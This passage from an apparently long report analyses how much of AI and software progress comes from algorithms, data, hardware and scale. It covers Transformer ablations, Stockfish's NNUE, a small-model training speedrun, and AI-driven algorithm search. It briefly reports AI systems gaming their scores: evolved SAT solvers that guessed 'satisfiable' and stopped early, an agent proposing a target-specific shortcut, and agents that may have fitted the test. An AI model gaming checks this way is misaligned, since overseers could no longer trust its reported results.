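The first two rows are the scale-dependent changes, and together they account for 88%. The 2.6× is close to the product of 1.33× from the post-2017 components and 2× from mixture-of-experts models. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) calculates that 2.6× over 11 years is only 9% a year.

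The reconstruction is still 6.5 times smaller than the 22,000× from Ho and colleagues' data. Better data, other small innovations or errors in the extrapolation could explain the difference.

One invention can produce years of apparent progress if compute keeps growing. Suppose a laboratory had adopted the Transformer in 2017 and never improved it, but had increased its compute 4.1-fold each year, the average growth rate for notable models. The Transformer's advantage over an LSTM would have grown by about 63% a year, from 77× in 2017 to about 1,400× in 2023. Someone comparing the laboratory's models with LSTMs would have recorded six years of steady algorithmic progress.

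The measured rate also depends on the reference model. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts Transformers. The efficiency of these models grows by 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but it is always 2× that of ordinary Transformers, so the growth rate relative to those is zero. A high rate of progress over an old method therefore doesn't imply any improvement on current methods.

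People with little compute gained much less than the total suggests. At 10¹⁶ operations, the algorithmic gains together come to perhaps 20×, less than the 32× that Moore's law would give over ten years.

### How firm the decomposition is

The Transformer's 352× gain is an extrapolation. The largest LSTM runs used about 10¹⁷ operations, so the estimate assumes the curve holds for runs up to 100,000 times larger. The final experiments took three days on eight graphics processors.

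Small errors in the exponents have a large effect on the total at that distance. Gundlach and colleagues varied the gap between the LSTM's and the Transformer's exponents by 25% in each direction. When they kept the losses measured at 10¹⁶ operations fixed, the total ranged from 485× to 35,860×. When they changed the exponent and nothing else in the formula, it ranged from 17× to 2.16 million×. The first range is more reasonable, because the second also changes the measured losses. An earlier version of the paper put the total at 6,930×, about twice the current figure. The scale-dependent share was 89% in that version, and the two scale-dependent changes supply most of the gain throughout the sensitivity tests, so their share is more certain than the total.

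Tuning may also have biased the comparison. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers, but Gundlach and colleagues found very little work on scaling LSTMs. They did make some changes to improve the LSTM. For example, removing dropout, a standard technique for preventing overfitting, reduced the loss of one LSTM from 6.5 to 5.9. A better recipe for large LSTMs might still reduce the difference in exponents. Tuning has had a similar effect on comparisons of optimizers, where recent work has shown that plain gradient descent does almost as well as newer methods with the right settings.

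Other evidence suggests that the 88% scale-dependent share is too low. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites two studies in which the gain from mixture-of-experts models grows with compute. One estimates a gain of 7× at 10²² operations and the other 20× at 10²⁰. The studies disagree about the size of the gain, but even keeping the assumed 2× and counting it as scale-dependent would raise the share to 97%. The example of zero growth would also no longer hold, because the lead over ordinary Transformers would not be constant.

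*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that past gains depended on scale but offers another possible reason. Researchers may have developed methods suited to large training runs because they expected compute to keep growing. With a fixed compute budget, they might have found more ways to improve small runs, as some university laboratories do. No experiment has tested this, but if it is true, the 9% a year understates what researchers could have achieved without more compute.

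### How much came from better data

Gundlach and colleagues trained all their models on the same collection of web text and tested how well the models predicted that text, so their experiments couldn't detect gains from better data. Beren (2025) argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that such gains make up most of what people call algorithmic progress. Developers have moved from raw web pages to carefully filtered text and text written by other models, and they spend billions of dollars on data.

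The largest savings come from distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the original BERT's performance with 3% of its training compute. This 33-fold saving leaves out the compute used to train BERT. Distillation greatly reduces the compute needed to copy existing abilities, but it is less useful for training the best model in the world.

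Patel and Han ran a direct test in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2026). They chose a published model recipe and a public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained models on different combinations of recipe and text. The oldest recipe was GPT-2's, and the oldest text came from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. The newest collection contained pages that a trained classifier had selected as useful. Because the training text varied, they compared the models on ten fairly easy sets of questions, most of them multiple choice.

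At 10¹⁹ operations, the newer data gave a 12.0× gain and the newer recipes 3.7×, so data accounts for 66% of the combined gain on a log scale. The two gains multiply to 44×, but the measured gain from changing both was only 1.57× a year, or about 15× over the six years. Patel and Han call the two kinds of improvement mostly independent because adding their separate effects explains 88% of the variation in test scores. But effects on scores can add even when savings in compute do not multiply, and these savings seem to overlap about as much as those in Gundlach's ablations.

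The comparison starts after the Transformer's introduction, so it leaves out the largest change in Gundlach's decomposition. Better data probably contributed more than later changes to models, at least in small training runs. Small models have little capacity to spare for poor text, and Patel and Han expect careful data selection to matter less in large ones. Forethought cites a study in which filtering helped at low compute and became harmful at high compute. Patel and Han also think research on models was valuable mainly because it made very large training runs possible, by preventing failures such as running out of memory or losing numerical stability. A compute-equivalent gain measured in a small run does not include that benefit.

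### Tallies by people inside and outside the laboratories

Byrnes divides progress in language models into five kinds and gives a number for only some of them. The Transformer made a large difference, and he guesses that other improvements to the core learning method add up to less than 10× since 2018, or about 30% a year. Better data and methods for handling long texts also mattered, but he can't estimate how much. Another group, including training models to reason or follow instructions, gave them new abilities that efficiency doesn't describe well.

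The fifth kind is engineering for particular hardware, which saves time without reducing the number of operations. FlashAttention, for example, made some training runs three times faster. Byrnes argues that the gains from this work are limited, because a processor can't be busy more than 100% of the time. Much of the work only keeps performance from falling as machines become larger and harder to coordinate. The public speed records for training small models show this kind of work in more detail.

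As a check, Byrnes looks at nanochat, a small language model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, and training nanochat costs $73, about 600 times less. He suggests that cheaper hardware contributed 6×, better learning methods 5×, engineering 2.5× and better data 8×. On a log scale, data would account for 45% of the gain that didn't come from hardware, learning methods 35% and engineering 20%. Byrnes chose these factors to fit the total and measured none of them, so they show only that his account could be right. He also says he has no experience training language models.

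Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has much better access to the facts and describes faster progress. In a 2025 essay that Byrnes quotes, Amodei wrote that every leading AI company regularly finds improvements that multiply the value of its compute. Many are small, around 1.2×, some are around 2×, and "every once in a while" one is about 10×. He guessed that the total was about 4× a year, up from an estimate of 1.68× in 2020.

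On a log scale, one 10× improvement equals nearly thirteen 1.2× improvements. The rare large improvements could therefore account for much of the total gain, though Amodei doesn't say how often they occur. None would count as a jump by AI Impacts' standard, because at 4× a year, a 10× improvement is only about 20 months of progress.

Byrnes estimates that Amodei's account implies a gain of at least 3,000× over seven years of Transformers, but he doubts that total and suspects that it counts some improvements twice. Suppose a company buys more chips and utilization falls from 60% to 40%, then its engineers restore it to 60%. The engineers might report a 1.5× improvement, but an outsider would see only more chips working at the usual 60%. The total may also be too high because improvements overlap. If companies measure each one separately and multiply the results, they will overestimate the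 combined gain, as Gundlach and colleagues found on a small scale. Without the companies' records, outsiders can't tell how large either error is.

In an Epoch AI review, Ho's best guess is an even higher rate of 10× a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2× and 50×. This rate includes gains from better data and the later stages of training as well as better algorithms. The published estimates in the review range from about 1.1× to 300× a year once their error ranges are included.

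Ho points out a difficulty with his own guess. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 appeared almost six years apart, so progress of 10× a year would make the second about a million times more efficient, and their designs don't look different enough for that. He thinks better data and scale-dependent gains both help explain the high estimates, though perhaps not fully. Scale-dependent methods can't easily account for the way models have kept improving over the past year without much growth in training compute.

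The importance of software also depends on which models one compares. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) divides improvements in benchmark scores among larger training runs, methods shared across the industry, and methods particular to one company. Between the first and last of the leading models it studied, larger runs account for more than 100% of the improvement. But the smallest model able to reach a given score became much smaller, and shared and company-specific methods contributed about equally to that reduction.

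### Reasoning models

The best candidate for a recent jump is the reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers. OpenAI released the first well-known examples, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. Developers train such models partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards attempts that reach a correct answer.

Epoch AI reports Ho and Berg's estimate that early reasoning models brought a roughly 10× gain in efficiency on science and mathematics tests. That equals a little over two years of progress at 2.83× a year, the rate Gundlach and colleagues take from Ho's earlier work, or one year at 10× a year. The gain would reach AI Impacts' ten-year mark only if progress had previously been slower than about 26% a year. The estimate counts only training compute, and reasoning models cost considerably more to run.

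A broader measure gives a similar result. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines 38 benchmarks into one scale, on which the best models improved by an average of 0.55 units a year. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 1.81 in June 2024, and o1-mini scored 2.16 about three months later. At the average rate, that gain would have taken almost eight months, so o1-mini was about five months ahead of the trend.

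However, the average includes the reasoning models themselves. From GPT-4 in March 2023 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet 15 months later, scores rose by only 0.21. Compared with that slower trend, o1-mini was nearly two years ahead, which is a noticeable step but well short of ten years.

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds a lasting increase in the rate of progress, with the best score on a related index growing about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. A higher rate doesn't put any one model far ahead of its predecessor. At 1.9 times the old rate, the best models would take about 11 years to get ten years ahead of the old trend. The estimated change came several months before the first reasoning models, so they may not be the whole cause, though such changes are hard to date precisely.

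Reasoning models may also owe much of their success to scale. Reinforcement learning is an old technique, but a model has to solve some problems before it can learn from rewards. Beren thinks the method started to work on language models because ordinary training had made them good enough to succeed some of the time. Forethought notes that small models stop improving at a much lower level, and thinks the gain probably grows with scale. Nobody has yet measured how the compute-equivalent gain from reasoning training changes with scale, as Gundlach and colleagues did for the Transformer.

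## Chess engines and training speed records: improvement logged one change at a time

The chess engine Stockfish and a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible are public projects that log their improvements change by change, whereas AI companies keep their records private.

### Half a century of chess ratings

The Elo scale turns game results into differences in strength. A player rated d points above an opponent is expected to score 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) points per game, with a draw worth half a point. A 50-point lead means a score of 57%, and a 200-point lead 76%. Each extra rating point multiplies the odds by the same factor, so the scale is already logarithmic. A change's log share is therefore its share of the total Elo gain.

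Grace found that chess programs gained around 50 rating points a year over four decades, with about half the gain coming from faster hardware, though that share is uncertain. In the 1970s, Ken Thompson played versions of his program Belle against each other and found that searching one move deeper, which takes about six times as much computing, added about 200 points. Each extra move of depth added less once programs passed a rating of 2,000.

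AI Impacts examined the rating of the best chess program on the Swedish Chess Computer Association's list from 1984 to 2018 and found no jump equal to ten years of progress at the usual rate. The most noticeable rise came between the end of 2007 and the end of 2008, when the top rating increased by about 300 points. That was six years of progress in one year, so the rating reached that level about five years early.

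Some of this step came from hardware. The association switched to faster computers with four times as many cores just as a new program, Deep Rybka 3, took the lead, and the average program on the list gained 120 points. That leaves about 180 points for better software. If software had been adding 25 points a year, the software gain came about six years early. Removing hardware from both the step and the trend makes the step look slightly larger, but still less than ten years.

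### How Stockfish tests a change

Stockfish is a free chess engine improved by volunteers. Since 2013 they have tested changes on Fishtest, a network of donated computers that plays the new version against the old one. Most changes are worth a few Elo points at best, so testers need many games to distinguish a real gain from luck.

Suppose developers want to distinguish a gain of 2 points from no gain. As results come in, Fishtest calculates how much more likely those results are if the change gains 2 points than if it gains nothing, and adds the logarithm of that ratio to a running total. The change passes if the total reaches 2.94 and fails if it reaches −2.94. The threshold of 2.94 is ln(0.95/0.05), which limits false passes and false failures to about 5% each.

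A gain of 2 points raises the average score only from 50% to 50.29%. If 60% of games are draws, testing a change that gains 2 points takes about 64,000 games on average, and testing one that gains 4 points takes about 24,000. A test of fixed length with the same error rates would take about 131,000 games. The developers adjust the two hypotheses from time to time. A change that passes in fast games normally has to pass again in slower ones.

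By the project's own estimate, small changes accumulated over almost 14 months made Stockfish 11, released in January 2020, 50 points stronger than Stockfish 10. That is about 44 points a year from software alone, while Grace's long-run figures imply 25. The two rates aren't strictly comparable, because an engine tends to have a larger lead over its own earlier versions than over unrelated programs.

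### A neural network replaces the hand-written evaluation

A chess engine searches through possible moves and estimates how good the resulting positions are. Until August 2020, Stockfish made these estimates with a hand-written formula that weighted features such as extra pieces, pawn structure and king safety. The project then added an efficiently updatable neural network, or NNUE, trained to evaluate positions using millions of examples that a moderately deep search had already scored.

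Neural networks are usually too slow for an engine that examines millions of positions a second. NNUE avoids much of the work because consecutive positions are nearly identical. In the first version, each input represented one piece on one square, together with the position of one side's king. There were about 41,000 possible inputs for each side, but at most 30 were active at once, one for each piece other than the kings. The first layer added up a list of 256 numbers for every active input. An ordinary move switched one input off and another on, so the program subtracted one list and added another instead of adding up to 30 lists again. When a king moved, the program had to recalculate the sum for that side. The remaining layers were small.

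Stockfish's developers adopted NNUE from outside the project rather than reaching it through a series of small tests. Yu Nasu introduced the design in 2018 for shogi, or Japanese chess, and Hisayori Noda adapted it to a separate copy of Stockfish. NNUE was already far stronger than the hand-written formula when the project merged it.

The project's notes on the merge report two matches between the network and the old evaluation:

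| Time per game | Processor threads | Games | Wins | Losses | Draws | Elo gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds, plus 0.1 per move | 1 | 60,000 | 24,193 | 8,543 | 27,264 | 92.8 |
| 20 seconds, plus 0.2 per move | 8 | 40,000 | 12,756 | 2,677 | 24,567 | 89.5 |

With more computation, the network won 4.8 games for every loss, compared with 2.8 in the faster match. Its Elo gain was slightly smaller, though, because draws rose from 45% to 61% of games. Whether its advantage grew therefore depends on whether one counts draws.

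The network's gain of about 93 points was a large step for Stockfish, equal to roughly two years of small changes at the earlier rate of 44 points a year. It would account for 68% of the total gain in a year that also had 44 points of ordinary improvements, but only 17% over ten years at that rate.

### A contest to train a small language model

The training contest began in 2024 with a program that took 45 minutes to train a model the size of the smallest GPT-2 (124 million parameters). Contestants try to reach a loss of 3.28 on a fixed collection of web text in the least time, using eight Nvidia H100 processors (Jordan 2024, *Modded-NanoGPT*). They can change almost anything except the text. Because results vary between runs, they also have to show, at a significance level of 1%, that the average loss meets the target.

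The table gives Jordan's times for the first 21 records. The steps are calculated from those times, and the types are a rough classification based on his short descriptions. "Method" means a change to the network or how it learns, and "code" means a change to how the hardware carries out the work.

| Record | Date | Main change | Minutes | Step | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | May 2024 | Starting program | 45 | – | – |
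| 2 | Jun 2024 | Learning rate, rotary position encoding | 31.4 | 1.43× | Method |
| 3 | Oct 2024 | Muon optimizer | 24.9 | 1.26× | Method |
| 4 | Oct 2024 | Improvements to Muon | 22.3 | 1.12× | Method |
| 5 | Oct 2024 | Four changes to the network | 15.2 | 1.47× | Both |
| 6 | Oct 2024 | Muon's extra work shared between processors | 13.1 | 1.16× | Code |
| 7 | Oct 2024 | Newer version of PyTorch | 12.0 | 1.09× | Code |
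| 8 | Nov 2024 | Separate input and output tables | 10.8 | 1.11× | Method |
| 9 | Nov 2024 | Shortcuts between layers, other changes | 8.2 | 1.32× | Method |
| 10 | Nov 2024 | Lower-precision numbers | 7.8 | 1.05× | Code |
| 11 | Nov 2024 | More shortcuts, doubled learning rate | 7.2 | 1.08× | Method |
| 12 | Nov 2024 | FlexAttention, longer context | 5.03 | 1.43× | Both |
| 13 | Nov 2024 | Gradually widening attention | 4.66 | 1.08× | Method |
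| 14 | Dec 2024 | Extra embeddings in attention | 4.41 | 1.06× | Method |
| 15 | Dec 2024 | Rearranged embeddings, faster code | 3.95 | 1.12× | Both |
| 16 | Dec 2024 | Split embeddings, attention in blocks | 3.80 | 1.04× | Both |
| 17 | Dec 2024 | Fewer embeddings, one less attention layer | 3.57 | 1.06× | Method |
| 18 | Jan 2025 | Tighter limit on output values | 3.40 | 1.05× | Method |
| 19 | Jan 2025 | Lower-precision output layer, other changes | 3.142 | 1.08× | Both |
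| 20 | Jan 2025 | Merged matrices, attention changes | 2.992 | 1.05× | Both |
| 21 | Jan 2025 | Smaller batches | 2.933 | 1.02× | Method |

New timing rules then added almost four seconds to the time for record 21. METR (2026), a research organization that measures the abilities of AI systems, reports that the contest had reached 82 records and a total speedup of 33× by April 2026. In the latest update, a social media post from June, Wang (2026) reported that the record had fallen from 79.7 to 77.34 seconds. If that time is accepted, the total speedup is 35×.

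The largest step, record 5, accounts for 11% of that total on a log scale. Records 2 and 12 account for 10% each, record 9 for 8% and record 3 for 7%, so the five largest steps together account for about 45%. From record 19 to record 82, training time fell by 57%, but METR found that no single record contributed more than 8%. The average record in that period cut the time by about 1.3%, so almost 30 of them would equal record 5.

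None of these steps comes close to a ten-year jump. Gundlach's *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* estimates a rate of 1.6× a year for training models of this size. At that rate, even record 5 equals about ten months of progress.

### Where the large steps came from

The early steps were large partly because contestants were catching up with published research. In an earlier analysis of the first 77 records, METR (2026) used an AI model to classify each idea by its origin. Ideas taken directly from papers or software libraries contributed a speedup of 6.7×, adapted ideas 3.0× and ideas invented for the contest 1.6×. These factors multiply to roughly the 31× total at that point, and inventions account for only 14% of it on a log scale.

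The size of a speedup is a poor measure of how original the idea was. Record 12 cut the time by 30%, mainly by adopting FlexAttention, a newly released tool for programming attention. The contest gives no credit for work done elsewhere, so that 30% includes the benefit of a sophisticated library that other people had written. Record 58 introduced a form of attention with no clear precedent and cut the time by 3.1%. Its inventor found it after about three days of trying ideas from a list of some 30.

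The best-known invention from the contest is Muon, an optimizer. An optimizer is the part of a training program that determines how to adjust the network's parameters. The adjustments for one layer form a matrix that is usually strong in a few directions and weak in many others. Muon makes these strengths nearly equal. Calculating this exactly would be too slow, so Muon applies the formula 3.4445x − 4.7750x³ + 2.0315x⁵ to every strength x five times, which requires only matrix multiplications. Strengths of 1 and 0.1 both end up at about 0.7.

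Muon gave a 1.26× speedup when it first appeared. Record 4 came from refining it, and record 6 came from dividing its extra calculations among the processors. Together, the three records gave a 1.63× speedup, and the first accounts for 47% of that gain on a log scale. Even for this breakthrough, tuning within two weeks contributed about as much as the original idea. Developers have since used Muon to train much larger models, including Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5.

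### Learning methods and faster code

Records that changed only the learning method produced 52% of the total log gain up to record 21, records that changed only the code produced 10%, and records that changed both produced 37%. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* gives rough estimates of the time saved by individual changes in a later period in 2025. By these estimates, changes to the learning method saved about 19 seconds, and engineering changes saved about 9 seconds, a third of the total.

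Gundlach gets a much smaller figure for engineering. He used AI models to estimate the number of operations in each record and found that fewer operations explained nearly all of the speedup, leaving about 1.1× for everything else. But records 6, 7 and 10 changed only the code, and their speedups alone multiply to 1.33×.

By early 2025, the model needed 0.73 billion training tokens instead of 10 billion, or 13.7 times fewer, and training time had fallen 15-fold, so the time per token had improved by only 1.1×. Some new learning methods, including Muon, added work for each token. Faster code probably offset much of that extra work, much as the engineers in Byrnes's example only restored lost utilization.

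### How far the logs can be trusted

Many entries in the training contest combine several changes (record 5 has four and record 20 has five), so the largest steps partly reflect how contestants grouped their changes. Stockfish's developers usually test changes separately, which makes the step sizes more reliable. Their public test site also keeps failed attempts, while the training contest lists only successes. One contestant told METR that about 20 of the 25 hours spent on a record with a 0.7% improvement had gone into exploring ideas, most of which failed.

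Some official times are calculated from relative measurements. A contestant who can't reproduce the previous record time exactly runs the old and new programs on the same machine and subtracts the difference from the official time. In one case, a program ran in 86.22 seconds on the contestant's machine, but the official record became 85.58 because the old program had also run slower than its official time. This method corrects for some differences between machines, but small errors can accumulate over dozens of records.

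A fixed task also favors tuning. Any new approach has to beat a program that dozens of people have tuned for the same model, text and processors, so a promising method that still needs work may never appear in the log. The rules also exclude some improvements. In January 2025, one contestant reached the target in 2.77 minutes, when the official record was 2.992, by dividing the text into tokens more efficiently. Jordan didn't count the run because it changed the token stream. The same rule prevents the contest from measuring gains from better training data.

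A contest at one model size also can't show gains that depend on scale, and some of its improvements may work only at that size. Jordan concedes, for example, that limits on output values are unlikely to help large models. But when he scaled up the October 2024 program to a model with 1.5 billion parameters, he matched the largest GPT-2 on a test of everyday reasoning for $233, compared with $576 for the standard program. That is a 2.5× saving. Records 6 and 7, set at about the same time, were 3.4× and 3.75× faster than the original small program. The two comparisons use different targets, but they suggest that most of the gain carried over to a model 12 times larger.

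Contestants can also fit their programs too closely to the target. The contest's maintainer told METR that he would reject an AI agent's proposal to stop updating part of the network once the loss was within about 0.001 of the target. The trick saves time in the contest but is of little use for training anything else.

A contest may eventually become too easy to measure further progress. *Speedrunning Relational Foundation Model Pretraining* (2026) describes a similar contest for models that learn from databases, in which the record fell from more than 41 minutes to just over five. The latest program was already well past the target at its first scheduled check, and checking took 60% of the measured time. A program that learned twice as fast would still be checked first at the same point in training, so the contest would record little or no improvement until the organizers changed the schedule.

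## Algorithms found by AI systems

Volunteers write changes to the chess engine Stockfish, and the changes that pass an automatic test are kept. Several AI systems now search for better algorithms in the same way, with a language model writing the changes. Most of their published results so far are improvements to existing programs, although in 2026 language models also began to prove new theorems.

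### How the search works

The best-known of these systems is AlphaEvolve, from the company Google DeepMind. As Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, explain, a user supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change and writes a function that scores any version of it. AlphaEvolve then repeats four steps:

1. Take one program from a database of earlier attempts, along with a few other good ones for inspiration.
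2. Show them and their scores to a language model, and ask for changes to the code.
3. Make the changes, run the new program and score it.
4. Add the program and its score to the database.

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) compares AlphaEvolve's search to natural selection. AlphaEvolve's database keeps some unusual programs as well as the best ones, so that the search doesn't settle on one approach too early. When Novikov and colleagues had the language model start from the original program every time, results were worse on both problems they tested. The open-source system *CodeEvolve* (2025) works similarly and matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmarks.

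AlphaEvolve has to score programs quickly because its search typically uses thousands of samples from its language models. Scoring one program can take about 100 hours of computing if many machines share the work. The system can't handle problems where a person has to carry out an experiment to score each solution.

The score also has to be reliable, because the search will exploit any mistake in it. Yu, Liang and colleagues at Nvidia, whose work on satisfiability appears below, first ran 20 rounds without fixed rules about correctness. Seven failed and eight made the solver much worse. Some changes made the solver guess that a formula was satisfiable and stop early. Designing a good score can take longer than the search. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months finding the constraints and rewards that would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions.

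A search of this kind favors tuning because a change that makes a program 2% faster scores better at once, while a new method may need years of engineering or larger problems before it beats the old one. GRASP performed worse than the older POSIT on most problem sets, and the number field sieve is slower than the quadratic sieve on numbers under 100 digits. A search that timed programs on those problems would have ranked both breakthroughs below the methods they later replaced. Keeping unusual programs helps only if a new method stays in the database long enough for the search to improve it.

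Counting operations is a fairer test of a new method than timing it, because the count can show savings even on small inputs. With only four measurements, the fast Fourier transform needs half as many operations as the direct formula, and Strassen's method saves one multiplication on 2-by-2 matrices. This may be one reason AI systems have most clearly found new methods in matrix multiplication.

### Small matrix products

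In 2022, DeepMind's AlphaTensor, which used reinforcement learning rather than a language model, found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices with 47 multiplications. Strassen's method, applied twice, needs 49. But the 47-multiplication method works only in arithmetic modulo 2, where the only numbers are 0 and 1, and 1 + 1 = 0.

AlphaEvolve found a method for multiplying two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. It did this by improving a program that searches for such methods, and the final version of that program took 15 successive changes. AlphaEvolve also reduced the best known count for 13 other combinations of matrix sizes by 1.3% to 4.5%. The largest reduction was from 66 multiplications to 63. DeepMind published the methods, and anyone can check them by multiplying out the terms.

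The 48-multiplication method can be applied recursively to blocks of larger matrices, which gives it an exponent of 2.792, compared with 2.807 for Strassen's method. For 4,096-row matrices, it uses about 12% fewer multiplications than Strassen's method. On a log scale, Strassen accounts for 93% of the reduction from 64 multiplications to 48, and AlphaEvolve for 7%. Theorists had reached much lower exponents decades earlier, so a survey like Sherry and Thompson's would not count AlphaEvolve's result as progress.

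For matrices of ordinary real numbers, AlphaEvolve's version is worse than Strassen's at any practical size. It still uses complex multiplications, each of which takes at least three real ones. Saving one multiplication in 49 makes up for that only after 54 levels of splitting, which requires a matrix with about 10³² rows.

### Google's data centers and chips

Google also used AlphaEvolve on its own software. These results are self-reported, but Google put some of them into everyday use.

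One task was to decide which machine in a data center should run a new job. A machine that runs out of memory while its processor is half idle wastes the rest of the processor. AlphaEvolve found a simple rule. If a job would take a share c of a machine's free processor capacity and a share m of its free memory, the machine's score is

−(c + m + m/c + c/m).

The scheduling rule gives a score of −3 to a machine on which the job would take half of the free processor capacity and half of the free memory. A machine on which the job would take 80% of the processor capacity and 20% of the memory scores −5.25. The job therefore goes to the first machine, where the two resources run out together. In Google's measurements, the rule recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's total computing capacity.

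Another task was to speed up a kernel, a low-level routine that carries out one operation on a chip. AlphaEvolve found a better way to divide large matrix multiplications into pieces. With this change, a kernel used in training Google's Gemini models ran 23% faster on average than the version experts had designed, and Gemini's training time fell by 1%. At the rate of progress that Ho and colleagues estimated for language models, 2.7× a year, a 1% reduction is less than four days of progress. But Google says that optimizing the kernel took days instead of several months.

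AlphaEvolve also made a FlashAttention kernel 32% faster. It removed unnecessary bits from a circuit in a chip design, though other design tools independently found the same improvement.

### Satisfiability solvers

*Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) applied the same idea to whole satisfiability solvers, which have tens of thousands of lines of code. Its system, SATLUTION, started from five solvers from the 2024 SAT Competition. In each round, one language model planned changes and another wrote them. The new solver had to pass correctness tests, including an independent check of its proofs that formulas had no solution. If it passed, 800 computers ran it on the 400 problems from the 2024 competition in about an hour.

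After 70 rounds, Yu and colleagues tested the evolved solvers on the 2025 competition problems, which the system had not used. The best three solved 347, 345 and 344 problems, compared with 334 for the official winner and 331 for the runner-up. Yu and colleagues ran all the solvers themselves, on hardware on which the official solvers did slightly better than in the competition. On the 2022 competition problems, the best solvers from 2005 to 2020 improved by about nine problems a year. If the two sets are comparable, a lead of 13 problems equals a little over a year of human progress.

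Performance improved quickly in the first five to ten rounds, when the system combined the strengths of its starting solvers, and more slowly after that. Later changes adjusted how the solver learns and shortens clauses, let it choose between heuristics based on recent results, and stored the lists of watched literals more compactly. Yu and colleagues could not measure what each change contributed, because the additions totaled more than 10,000 lines and depended on one another.

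The choice of baseline matters here as much as it did for Karmarkar. AutoSAT, a system by Sun and colleagues, uses language models to rewrite a solver's heuristics. It beat MiniSat, including versions with tuned parameters, on 12 of 19 sets of problems, but it beat the much newer Kissat on only four.

The SAT Competition has since put AI-generated and AI-tuned solvers in separate categories, where they can't win the regular prizes (*Competition Tracks*). The 2026 winner of the main track combined Kissat with a tool that exploits symmetries in a formula, and solved 276 problems (SAtRes, *Our FLoC 2026*, 2026). Because of the separate categories, we can't tell from this win whether people still write better solvers than AI systems do.

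### Faster training code

*The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka and colleagues, 2025) turned records from the contest to train a small language model into 19 tasks for AI agents. In each task, an agent received the program behind one record and had to reproduce the improvement behind the next. Some versions included hints, which ranged from pseudocode to a description like a research paper's. In mid-2025, the agents struggled even with detailed hints.

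Anthropic gives each new version of its model Claude a program that trains a small AI model, and asks it to make the program run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a 4× speedup. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that Claude Opus 4 averaged about 3× in May 2025, and that by April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview averaged about 52×.

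These figures are self-reported, and Anthropic warns against relying on the 52× figure. The multiple depends on how much room for improvement the starting program leaves, as it did with Leiserson's plain Python, and it doesn't mean real training runs became faster. The comparison between models is more informative because they all started from the same program. On a log scale, the newer model's speedup was 3.6 times the older one's. The comparison with people is less clear because it covers less than a day of human work. Dozens of contestants reached about 35× in two years on a different program.

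Sakana AI's *ShinkaEvolve in Action* reports a similar result from a programming contest. Its system made the team's hand-written code 10 times faster, using 320 attempts and about $60 of computing. Code written for a contest probably also left plenty of room for improvement.

In another Anthropic experiment, agents came closer to inventing methods. They had to find ways for a weaker AI model to supervise a stronger one. In about a week, two researchers recovered 23% of the performance lost by relying on the weaker supervisor. The agents recovered 97%, using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of computing. They designed every experiment themselves, although people had chosen the problem and how to score the results. The result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models, so the agents may have found methods that suited the test better than the underlying problem.

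### Proofs instead of scores

Researchers can also check a new algorithm with a mathematical proof, which can show that it needs fewer steps than another algorithm on every large enough input, including inputs too large to test. A search that relies on proofs is therefore less likely to favor incremental tuning.

In August 2026, OpenAI announced ten results from its Astra model in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. The topics included quantum complexity and lattice cryptography, and every problem had been open for at least a decade. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes OpenAI's estimate that finding the solutions would cost roughly $2,000 at its prices for an existing model. Channel Insider's *OpenAI Says Unreleased Astra Model Advanced 10 Long-Standing Math Problems* (2026) noted that independent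 review was still pending.

On October 6, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts from another unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of results. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, and the average result took as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*.

The most important claim for algorithms in OpenAI's release is a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* lists among the unconfirmed results. If the conjecture is true, no fast algorithm for many problems can guarantee a better approximation than the best ones already known, unless fast exact algorithms also exist for a huge class of problems thought to be hard. A proof would be a major theoretical advance,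 but it would establish limits on future algorithms and would not speed up existing ones. Researchers have also used AlphaEvolve to prove new limits on approximation for a version of the traveling salesman problem. Press coverage of OpenAI's release has not singled out any faster algorithms, though a collection of this size may well contain some.

Checking of the proofs has only begun. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on October 7 because of a sign error and revised 14 others. About 42% of the main results have a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step of a proof. A Lean version makes a logical error much less likely, but people still have to judge whether the formal statement matches the original problem and whether the result is new.

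### Compared with the historical breakthroughs

The table sorts the main results on algorithms and programs. "Better constant" here includes better heuristics within an existing method.

| Result | Compared with | Gain | Type | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-by-4 complex matrices | Strassen's method | 2% fewer multiplications | New method | Anyone can check it |
| Data-center scheduling | Google's earlier rule | 0.7% of capacity | Better constant | Self-reported |
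| Gemini kernel | Experts' version | 1.23× | Better code | Self-reported |
| FlashAttention kernel | Compiler's version | 1.32× | Better code | Self-reported |
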